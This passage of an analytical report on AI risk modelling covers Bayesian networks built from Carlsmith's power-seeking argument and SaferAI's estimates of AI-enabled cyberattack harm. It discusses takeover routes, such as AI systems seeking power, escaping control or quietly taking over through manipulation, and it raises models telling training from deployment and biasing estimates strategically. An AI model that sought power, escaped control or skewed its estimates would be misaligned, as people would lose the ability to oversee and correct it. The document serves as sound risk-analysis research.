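There are three ways for exactly two events to occur and three ways for exactly one, so every column adds up to 1. No probability is negative as long as t is between 0 and 1/4. Every value in that range fits all the judgements about single events and pairs, so those judgements don't determine t. With t = 1/8, the events behave like three separate coin tosses. With t = 1/4, the third event occurs exactly when both or neither of the other two occur, and with t = 0 it occurs exactly when only one of them does.

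Suppose the events are a cyberattack crisis, a disinformation crisis and a jobs crisis, and that society can cope with any two, but all three together lead to collapse with probability 0.4. The probability of collapse could then be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent, and no question about pairs of events would narrow that range.

The gap widens with more variables. A joint distribution of n two-state variables has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, while the probabilities of single events and pairs supply only n(n + 1)/2. Three variables need 7 numbers and get 6, while ten need 1,023 and get 55. Leaving arrows out of the network reduces how many numbers are needed, but pairwise probabilities still aren't enough wherever a variable has more than one parent. In the polycrisis network, someone still has to estimate how likely weak capacity is when false beliefs and alienation are both high.

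The most direct remedy is to ask experts about the triple. In the example, one extra answer determines t. But *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2024) describes asking about every triple as infeasible in most studies. Eleven variables with three states each have 495 pairs of states from different variables and 4,455 triples. It makes more sense to ask only about the few combinations that could lead to catastrophe.

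The maximum-entropy method instead chooses the distribution that adds the least structure to the judgements. In the example it gives t = 1/8, or a 5 per cent probability of collapse. This is a sensible default when nobody has reason to expect a three-way interaction. But Bales expects harms to combine in ways that make them worse, so a modeller who used maximum entropy on the polycrisis account could rule out part of that account by assumption.

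A noisy-OR is even less suitable. If one harm would cause a breakdown with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.3, a noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44 for both together, which is less than the sum of 0.5, whereas Bales claims that the combined harm exceeds the sum. In the three-event example, a noisy-OR in which two independent events are possible causes of the third can only give t = 1/8, because any influence would change the pairwise probabilities.

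Computing bounds gives a range, here 0 to 10 per cent, that contains every probability compatible with the experts' answers. The range may be too wide to base a decision on, but it shows the modeller which question to ask next.

### Salo and Roponen's methods

Ahti Salo and Juho Roponen, systems analysts at Aalto University in Finland, have developed both a way to compute such bounds and a way to find a single best-fitting distribution. The bounds come from *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which they wrote with Edoardo Tosoni and Derek Bunn. Experts say how many times more likely one state becomes if another is known to occur:

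C = P(a and b) / [P(a) × P(b)]

A ratio of 1 means the two are independent. The ratio is the same in both directions, which halves the number of questions. Experts can give a range instead of a single figure for the ratio, as well as for ordinary and conditional probabilities.

Each answer limits the possible probabilities of the full combinations of states. Before asking a new question, the software can work out which answers would be consistent with the earlier ones. It then searches for the joint distributions with the highest and lowest overall risk. The analyst can call the system safe if the highest risk is below the tolerable level, or unsafe if the lowest is above it. Otherwise, the experts need to supply more information.

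The team illustrated the method with a planned use of this kind, the safety assessment of a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. Nine variables, including earthquakes, water flow and the decay of the concrete barriers, gave 1,152 combinations. The team defined risk as the probability that the radiation dose to people would exceed a safety threshold, and took its ranges from an existing Bayesian network of the site.

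| Information used | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of single states | 0.576 |
| Adding ratios for the variables that the network links | 0.571 |
| Adding near-independence of the six variables without parents | 0.427 |

These figures are illustrative and don't indicate how safe the repository is. Some of the links were strong. A major earthquake, for example, made fast decay of the barriers between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. Yet adding all the links barely changed the bound, and most of the improvement came from stating which variables were almost unrelated. The empty cells of a matrix may therefore deserve more of the experts' time, which naturally goes to the influences they can think of. Even 0.427 may be higher than necessary, because variables that are nearly independent in pairs can still be related when three are considered together.

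The calculation requires consistent answers, but experts' answers often conflict, so Roponen and Salo look for the distribution that fits them best. Their program adds one variable at a time, matching the probabilities of single states exactly and the experts' answers about pairs as closely as possible. Experts can also declare two variables independent once certain other variables are known, which keeps the calculation small and provides the structure of a Bayesian network. Where several distributions fit equally well, the program tends to return one close to uniform, so it shares the weakness of maximum entropy.

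They applied this to the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces up to 2035. At a four-hour online workshop, experts from the military and the research community settled on 11 variables with three states each, which gives 177,147 combinations. The experts rated influences from −3 to +3, and the team converted the ratings into ratios from 1/3 to 3. Some answers were impossible. One implied that stable growth of the industry would make at least one level of printing cost more likely and none less likely, but the probabilities of the levels must add up to 100 per cent. The program still produced a distribution, in 3.9 seconds on a laptop. In it, printed spare parts had a 41 per cent probability of mattering little in both peace and crisis, and almost no chance of mattering if the forces had very limited access to the digital files needed to print them.

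Roponen and Salo advise the forces to start collecting such files soon if they want to print parts. This advice rests on a causal conclusion, but their ratios measure only association. The conclusion is plausible because nobody can print a part without a file. In the polycrisis case, the direction of causation is much less obvious, so the modeller would also need the directed matrix.

Students at Aalto have extended this work. Laurila (2023), in *Technology forecasting with a probabilistic cross-impact method*, applied the method to drones and found that military use became more likely than civilian use as drones became able to carry more. Lyly (2020), in *Asiantuntija-arvioiden määrittäminen todennäköisyyspohjaiseen ristivaikutusarviointiin*, a thesis on obtaining the expert judgements, expects larger studies to take much more time and to be difficult to run remotely. *Refining a probabilistic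 cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis* tried another interpretation of the experts' numbers and found no practical advantage. The two interpretations gave similar results for the most probable scenarios but significantly different results for less probable ones, which usually include the catastrophes.

### Testing the converted model

A second analyst can test the model by trying to rebuild it from Bales's article and the definitions of the variables, without seeing the diagram. It helps if the first analyst has recorded a source sentence for every arrow. Here each of the five arrows has one, but the thresholds, the one-year delay and all the probabilities have none. If the analysts disagree about an arrow that has a source, the text or the definitions are probably ambiguous. Agreement on an arrow without a source may only mean that they share assumptions.

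Rebuilding the model shows only that it matches the text. To test whether the text is right, the modeller should write down in advance what evidence would count against each causal arrow.

| Arrow | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| False beliefs to weak capacity | Regions where false beliefs spread handle the next emergency as well as similar regions where they didn't |
| Weak capacity to unemployment | Deep cuts to public services aren't followed by more job losses than in comparable places |
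| Unemployment to alienation | Surveys before and after a factory closes show no change among those who lost their jobs |
| Alienation to false beliefs | People who lose trust in politics are no more likely to accept new false claims a year later |
| Alienation to weak capacity | Public services recover as quickly after long periods of unrest as they do elsewhere |

None of these would be decisive alone, because comparable regions are hard to find and more capable AI could make an influence stronger or weaker. Bales grants that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, which is weak evidence against the first arrow, but expects that this could change.

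If either arrow to or from false beliefs were wrong, the loop in Bales's footnote would break, but a shorter loop could still run: alienation would weaken the state, raising unemployment and causing more alienation. Both loops need the arrows from unemployment to alienation and from weak state capacity to unemployment, so a modeller with time to investigate only one arrow should probably choose one of those two.

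## Networks built from arguments about loss of control

Several modellers have started from Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, probably because, unlike Bales's polycrisis account, it has a probability for every step.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true.

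| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
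| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent. A note from May 2022 raises the estimate to more than 10 per cent but gives no new figures for the premises. Raising only premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 57 per cent each would double the product. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises give results from about 1 to 40 per cent.

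### What a network adds to a chain

Each figure is conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying the six doesn't assume the premises are independent. But the product gives the probability of only one of the 64 cells in the joint distribution, the one in which all six premises are true. The chain leaves out any catastrophe in which a premise is false, and it doesn't show what each figure is based on.

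An analyst judging a policy needs to know what the figures depend on. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people are equally likely to respond well or badly to early AI failures. After a bad response, premise 4 has a probability of 0.9, and premise 5 has a probability of 0.5 if premise 4 is true. After a good response, the two figures are 0.4 and 0.175. Averaging over both responses gives Carlsmith's 65 and 40 per cent.

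A policy that guaranteed a good response would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 5.1 to 1.4 per cent. An analyst using only the chain might lower the probability of premise 4 to 40 per cent, forget that the policy also affects premise 5, and get 3.2 per cent.

Diagrams of this kind predate Carlsmith's report. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combined fault trees with influence diagrams, which resemble Bayesian networks but can also include decisions. It covered conditions that could lead to a catastrophe and interventions that could prevent one.

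### A large map with few numbers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. David Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, describes two aims: to map how the hypotheses in these debates are related, and to turn the map into software that can use probabilities. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) sets out the resulting model, which has these main parts:

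| Part of the model | Question |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general beliefs | What do cases such as human evolution suggest about AI? |
| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Which technologies could lead to it? |
| Growth in capabilities | Would progress be gradual or sudden, and could AI improve itself? |
| Learned optimisation | Could training produce a system that pursues goals of its own? |
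| Safety research | Which research could make a difference? |
| Failure modes | How could people lose control? |

The last part includes several routes to disaster. A single misaligned project could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Without such a project, people could still lose control gradually as many systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, or suddenly when many systems fail together. Competition could also destroy most of what people value even if every system does what its owner intends. Carlsmith's premises don't cover this route, because it doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

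The team quantified little of this. It planned to ask experts for probabilities and run simulations, and the 2022 report describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can use such estimates. Some questions could be calculated more directly. For example, the size and growth rate of a leading AI project determine how long it would take to produce more than half of the world's output. But most questions in the map have no such formula. The team also acknowledged that its failure modes were too clear-cut and that the model left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds with both aligned and misaligned systems.

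An arrow in the MTAIR map means that information about one variable should change the estimate of another. Some arrows are also causal, but the team warned that the map as a whole is not a causal model. An analyst therefore can't rely on it to predict the effect of a policy.

### Six sliders and a spread of opinion

In 2023 members of the project built a smaller, interactive model that does have numbers. The user sets a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises and can compare the result with those of the reviewers whom his employer, Open Philanthropy, had asked to assess the report. The reviewers' median result was 9.15 per cent. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the six steps.

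The model has about 150 elements, but its central calculation is still the product of six probabilities. The main additions concern how far to trust that product. One replaces each probability with a distribution that reflects how much the reviewers disagreed. Another combines the product with broader considerations, such as the accuracy of past predictions of catastrophe and of transformative technology. The user decides how much weight each of these gets.

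As the spread of opinion in the 2023 model widens, the median probability of catastrophe falls from Carlsmith's 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, but the mean hardly changes. To see why, suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and opinion on the probability of each is evenly divided between 0.1 and 0.9. If the two opinions are independent, the product is 0.01 a quarter of the time, 0.09 half the time and 0.81 a quarter of the time. The median is 0.09, but the mean is 0.25, the same as if each step had a probability of 0.5. A decision based on expected harm should use the mean.

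However, the model treats opinions on the six premises as independent, which its builders concede is probably wrong. Someone who is pessimistic about one premise is likely to be pessimistic about others. In the small example, if the two opinions always matched, the product would be either 0.01 or 0.81, and the mean would rise to 0.41. The model may therefore understate the average risk implied by the reviewers' views.

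Research fellows who discussed the model at a workshop had more basic objections. They doubted that a quiet takeover, in which a system gains power by legitimate means or through manipulation and economic pressure, would naturally include a stage of $1 trillion in damage. They also found premise 3 too broad. Even if alignment is hard, careful developers may have aligned systems that help defend against misaligned ones built by reckless developers. Anyone estimating premise 4 has to average over worlds with such defenses, worlds where warnings have already led to a strong response, and worlds where a takeover comes too fast for any response. Several participants suggested splitting premise 3 into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.

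They also wanted to replace "advanced capability" with measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which systems acquire these skills could matter. For instance, a system that understands its situation but plans poorly might make clumsy attempts at manipulation that serve as a warning. These are all problems with the variables, so better probabilities would not solve them.

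### Extracting a network with a language model

*AMTAIR*, a thesis by Valentin Meyer, tries to automate converting text into a network. In the first stage, a language model reads a document and lists the variables, their states and the influences between variables. A person can check this list before the second stage, when software generates a question for each probability the network needs. The language model answers with figures from the text where it can, converts words such as "likely" into numbers, and otherwise infers a plausible value. If probabilities are still missing, an algorithm fills them in using maximum entropy.

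Carlsmith's report became a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, with more than 100 probability questions. Since Carlsmith's main argument has only six probabilities, most of the network's numbers must come from the language model's interpretation of the report's text.

To see how much human readers agree, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, to work independently on converting a different paper, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account of how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. The two readers agreed almost perfectly on the main variables and links, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. For example, the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably suggest anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Each reader needed four to six hours, while the software took less than two minutes.

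This is some evidence that a text conveys structure better than it conveys numbers, although it comes from only two readers and one paper. It also mainly compares the readers with each other. Meyer reports that the software found the same main causal chain as the human readers and that its probabilities fell within their range, but gives no scores and leaves full validation to future work.

The thesis's own examples contain errors that software could find by recalculating each variable's probability from those of its parents. In the Carlsmith network, humanity loses power with probability 0.208, and catastrophe follows with probability 0.95 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. Catastrophe should therefore have a probability of 0.198, but the network lists 0.05. The 0.208 is exactly the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, so the extraction seems to have left out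 premises 4 and 5 at this point. In a simpler test about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, the overall probabilities for the sprinkler and the grass appear to be swapped.

Other problems are harder to detect. One sample passage describes power-seeking AI as an existential risk "without solved alignment". The extracted chain runs from AI development through an intelligence explosion and power-seeking to existential risk, but it has no variable for alignment, the condition that safety researchers most want to change. The instructions also require the language model to capture feedback loops but return a graph without cycles. Carlsmith discusses loops in which AI failures lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and a network would need time slices to represent these properly.

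Meyer acknowledges that the method handles unstated assumptions, complicated conditions and vague words poorly. "Significant" might mean 10 per cent in one text and 60 per cent in another. Repeated runs can also produce different networks. A current language model would probably make fewer mistakes than the GPT-4 and Claude versions Meyer used, but it can't recover a probability that the writer never had in mind.

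Meyer also uses the network to evaluate mandatory safety certification. Meyer starts by assuming that developers deploy a misaligned system with probability 0.7, and attributes this assumption to Carlsmith, though it is not among the six premises. Certification lowers the probability to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5 to 1.2 per cent. Reducing the 5 per cent in the same proportion gives between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent, so in this case the 23 variables add little to a simple multiplication.

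*Why They Disagree* (2025), a newer source for such networks, lists 143 mechanisms from debates about AI risk, with the chains of reasoning behind them. Some links in these chains are causal, such as the claim that a slower takeoff gives society time to respond. Others are steps in an argument, such as the inference that extinction scenarios are implausible because they rest on a misunderstanding of how AI works. Software that turned every link into a causal arrow would wrongly treat these inferences as causes.

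### Too many steps or too few routes

Critics of Carlsmith's approach argue that dividing a story into many necessary steps makes the estimated probability too low. Carlsmith accepts that this can happen, because people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In the illustration about good and bad responses, $1 trillion of damage is a sign that people are responding badly. Someone who overlooked this would put premise 5 at 34 per cent instead of 40, and would get a 4.3 per cent probability of catastrophe instead of 5.1.

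People may also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A forecaster who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent would give 53 per cent to a conclusion that needs six near-certain premises, and 12 per cent to one that needs twenty.

Toby Pilditch's network, built for a forecasting competition, shows another way extra steps can lower the result. Its 11 variables are arranged around means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal case, and it gives a 1.7 per cent probability of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gives a single probability of 65 per cent to his first premise, that people will be able to build the systems and afford to do so. Pilditch has one variable for feasibility and cost and another for a workable design, gives each 65 per cent, and treats them as independent, so the probability that both hold is only 42 per cent. If the two always coincided, the probability of catastrophe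 would be about 2.6 per cent.

In Pilditch's network, unlike in the chain, the probability that developers have an incentive to build and deploy a system falls from 80 to 1 per cent if they can see that it has misaligned goals and can escape control. But 30 of the 32 rows in the table for catastrophe contain a zero, so the network allows hardly more routes to catastrophe than the chain does.

Carlsmith replies that some outcomes require many things to happen, and that a shorter argument can hide this. A three-premise version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, also gives about 5 per cent. But Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence. A more informative test would give the long and short versions to separate groups, as psychologists do in experiments on "unpacking" an event into its parts.

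Other critics object to treating catastrophe as the outcome that requires a particular series of events. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival depended on six achievements and a cautious forecaster gave each a 90 per cent chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 47 per cent. The forecaster's reluctance to go above 90 per cent raises the estimated risk here, but lowers it in Carlsmith's version.

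Critics usually reply that people often get through dangers by improvising responses nobody predicted, without meeting any fixed list of conditions. Soares's side answers that AI is different because many developers are working on it and a mistake by any one could be fatal. The 2023 model's builders thought modellers should be uncertain about which framing is right and compare models of both kinds.

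A single chain also leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith calls the 5 per cent a lower bound and would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises, such as power-seeking by systems that people build out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. This addition doesn't cover catastrophes without power-seeking, including most of Bales's polycrisis.

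The total probability of disaster, however, depends on how often the routes occur together. Three routes with a probability of 5 per cent each could give a total anywhere from 5 per cent, if they always occur together, to 15 per cent, if they never do. A shared cause such as competition can raise the risk from each route, but it also makes the routes more likely to occur together, so the chance of at least one disaster is smaller than their separate probabilities suggest.

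Both sides would learn more by asking how likely a catastrophe is when each premise is false. The modeller has to state these probabilities to fill in a network's tables.

### What events have tested

Most of the evidence from events up to late 2026 concerns the first two premises. Companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and AI now outperforms leading experts in some kinds of research. It is still debatable whether current systems fully meet Carlsmith's definition, especially the requirement that they understand the value of power and use that understanding in their plans, but there is now little doubt about the incentives to build such systems.

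If an analyst sets both premises to 100 per cent and leaves the other four unchanged, the probability of catastrophe by 2070 rises from 5.1 to 9.9 per cent. But the other four figures should probably change too, because the arrival of these systems in the 2020s leaves more than 40 years for something to go wrong before 2070 and gives safety researchers less time to prepare than Carlsmith's original estimate allowed.

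The remaining premises are harder to test. Developers can't yet reliably align their systems, but premise 3 also depends on how attractive misaligned systems look to the people deciding whether to deploy them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims. One is that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, which researchers can test on existing models. Misaligned AI has not caused $1 trillion of damage, so premise 4 hasn't come true. Smaller failures can still show how well people respond to warnings, which affects both premise 4 and premise 5. Premise 6 is partly a judgement about what would make the future valuable, so no event could settle it.

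The networks do not reflect these developments. Carlsmith's six figures date from 2021, and the 2023 model uses them alongside the reviewers' estimates from 2022. Meyer's network still gives catastrophe a probability of 0.05, although Carlsmith had already raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. In Pilditch's network, the probability that people can build and afford the technology rises in a straight line to 65 per cent in 2070, which now looks far too slow. SaferAI's models of narrower harms are easier to update because they use AI test results as inputs.

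## Models that link AI test results to expected harm

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published three papers in December 2025 on turning AI test scores into estimates of harm. Touzet and colleagues write that developers mostly estimate risk by measuring what an AI model can do, but that a capability score is only an input to a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to get from capability scores to risk estimates, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

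The harm in these models is the money that victims lose in a year, which is much narrower than the catastrophes in earlier sections. But cyberattacks happen every day, so there are at least some records to compare the estimates with, whereas no such records exist for Carlsmith's later premises.

### Four factors and six steps

The method treats expected harm as a product:

harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

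AI could raise any of the four factors by drawing in new criminals, letting each one work faster, helping attacks succeed or making successful attacks more damaging. If it doubled all four, yearly harm would rise 16-fold.

The method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one down into the four factors, and estimate the factors for a baseline world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They then pick a test of AI capability for each factor, ask experts how the factor would change at different levels of performance on the test, and combine the answers in a simulation. SaferAI calls the increase over the baseline "uplift".

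### Nine scenarios out of 560

SaferAI describes a cyberattack by its actor, target and vector (type of attack). Five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, 16 sectors and seven vectors give 5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations. SaferAI pruned this small morphological field more heavily than a cross-consistency assessment would. It removed unrealistic combinations, and also those that were historically rare, that resembled others, or in which it expected AI to help attackers little. After redefining some vectors with cybersecurity experts, it had nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to sabotage of power grids and espionage by states.

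Because the team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help, a finding that AI helps in most of them is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. The team also dropped amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, which is sensible for a world without AI, but AI might make such attacks possible. The method would also have trouble with these attacks because no multiplier can describe an increase from zero. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* replies that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This may be true of the average year, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about catastrophes.

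### A ransomware scenario from baseline to simulation

In one scenario, criminals steal a small company's data, lock the originals and demand a ransom. The baseline has ten criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps. None has a probability below 50 per cent, but an attempt gets through all nine only 6.4 per cent of the time. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery and lost business. Expected harm is therefore

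10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team took its figures from police and government reports, security companies' surveys and past cases, which often disagree. One source put the average ransom at about $550,000 and another at $2.7 million. As a check, the team scaled up the ransoms in the scenario to cover all criminals in this business and got about $600 million a year, not far from a published total of $813 million for 2024. But the total can be about right even if the numbers multiplied to get it are wrong. Half as many attempts with twice the chance of success would give the same total, but AI could then raise the chance of success by less.

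SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice errors. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities it gave a cybersecurity expert to check, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

To measure AI capability, the team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. For each of ten factors, experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could do that task and all the easier ones. This produced 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence.

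Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, a procedure for reducing bias in which experts make estimates, discuss their reasons and estimate again. Some answers were still odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

The team then fitted a probability distribution to each answer and built a Bayesian network with arrows from the benchmark scores to the factors. In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. A pessimist's answers are therefore combined only with each other, whereas the 2023 model of Carlsmith's argument treated opinions on different premises as independent.

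Human experts worked only on this scenario, because the process takes weeks or months. For all nine scenarios, SaferAI used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different professional backgrounds. The table shows some of the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario, giving the most likely value with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Factor | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 | With AI that can do the hardest tasks |
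|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Chance of spreading through it | 65% | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

Multiplying the most likely values for all nine steps gives a success rate of about 11 per cent with the AI of October 2025 and 14 per cent with the more capable AI. Even if each group made no more attempts than before, successful attacks would rise from 128 a year to roughly 260 with the October 2025 AI and 500 with the more capable one. These figures only roughly indicate the size of the increase, because the team's own results average over each full distribution.

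### What raised the estimates

With the AI of October 2025, estimated harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with AI that could do the hardest tasks. Email fraud by amateurs had the largest increase at the 2025 level.

Murray and colleagues divided each change in harm among the factors by comparing the logarithms of their multipliers. For example, if one factor doubles and another quadruples, harm rises eightfold, and one-third of the increase is attributed to the first factor and two-thirds to the second. No factor contributed the most in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most, partly because the simulated experts thought that criminals who attack more often are more likely to get caught.

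In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues think that part of the fall came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a distribution with mean

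(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are most likely 12 attackers, but possibly as few as 5 or as many as 60. The mean is 18.8. If a simulated expert also considers 12 most likely but gives a range of 8 to 20, the mean falls to 12.7. Estimated harm would fall by a third, although the most likely number of attackers hadn't changed.

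The human experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario have a long upper tail, with more than three-quarters of the simulation runs giving less harm than the mean. Uncertainty also grew with AI capability in almost every scenario. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the estimates show, because the experts gave ranges for average damage and may not have allowed properly for rare, enormous attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends modelling such attacks separately.

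Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack to defend first. (Wisakanto and co-authors, who adapted nuclear-style risk assessment to AI, use broad probability bands instead.)

### Language models as estimators

In the one scenario where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if two factors are each 70 per cent too low, their product is too low by a factor of 11. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger than the simulated experts', in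 some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable AI, although they were told that it could do all the easier tasks too. The human experts became less certain as the AI became more capable, while the simulated experts' certainty showed no clear pattern. One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values, but eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of uplift to compare them with.

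Even if the human and language model estimates agreed perfectly, both could be wrong, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges. Neither the people nor the model had data on how benchmark scores affect real attacks. A language model also learns from what experts write, so it may repeat their opinions, right or wrong. In an earlier SaferAI test, two groups of human experts disagreed, and the model's estimates resembled those of one group.

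Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. More capable systems might bias their answers strategically. Newer language models are probably better forecasters than the one SaferAI used, but confirming this requires testing them on questions whose answers later become known.

### From a test score to a real attack

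The step from a benchmark score to a real probability is the weakest part of the method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that benchmarks typically don't link directly to real harm. It proposes multiplying the failure rate on a benchmark by the prevalence of the problem in actual use and by its severity. This requires fewer estimates than SaferAI's method but shows less of how a failure leads to harm.

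Some of the benchmarks SaferAI uses poorly match the factors. Experts had to use Cybench to estimate whether victims would pay a ransom. Its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well criminals could encrypt data, but many of the human experts found it hard to generalise from them to negotiating a ransom.

AI systems also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from a system that had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. This could overestimate or underestimate its ability, because it had solved only two of those 14 but also three much harder tasks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

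The scores soon went out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 per cent of Cybench in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55 per cent later that year. AI has improved greatly since then, so the estimates for AI that can do the hardest tasks are probably more relevant now. Once systems can solve every task in a benchmark, their scores no longer show which system is better, and the team has to choose a harder test and question the experts again.

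Other simplifications push the estimates in different directions, and nobody knows which of these errors is larger. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't respond, which makes the estimates too high if safeguards and defences work. Murray and colleagues reply that people can still get around the safeguards on leading AI models, and that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Two omissions make the estimates too low. The models include no allowance for unlisted routes to success, such as the base rate that Henrion recommends adding to a noisy-OR, and they leave out the likelihood that a higher success rate would attract more attackers.

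SaferAI's main defence is that publishing numbers makes mistakes easier to find. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly records showed no change, that would be strong evidence against it. The team also hopes to publish predictions before the results of uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These would be much better tests than agreement among experts. But AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI capability. Jackson and colleagues add that the no-AI baseline will become harder to observe as more attackers use AI.

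### Risk thresholds and the EU code

The EU code of practice calls for both "systemic risk modelling" (in Measure 3.3) and "systemic risk estimation". Touzet and colleagues similarly distinguish building scenarios from estimating their likelihood and severity. Because the code doesn't define "state of the art" modelling, a developer could presumably defend quite different methods. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes an alternative to SaferAI's approach. Jackson and colleagues describe it as using a Bayesian network, with defences included, to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a set threshold. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

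Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used SaferAI's method to compare the thresholds at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. The thresholds are hard to compare because companies word them differently. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to the additional harm it could cause. Anterola and colleagues converted both into expected yearly harm. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the other inputs were illustrative values they chose themselves. They considered the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

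Expected yearly harm may also be the wrong quantity for applying a law. California's SB 53 covers risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The ransomware scenario's baseline is 128 successful attacks a year at about $0.8 million each. If the number of attacks rose a thousandfold, the yearly total would exceed $100 billion, but no single attack would come close to the legal threshold.

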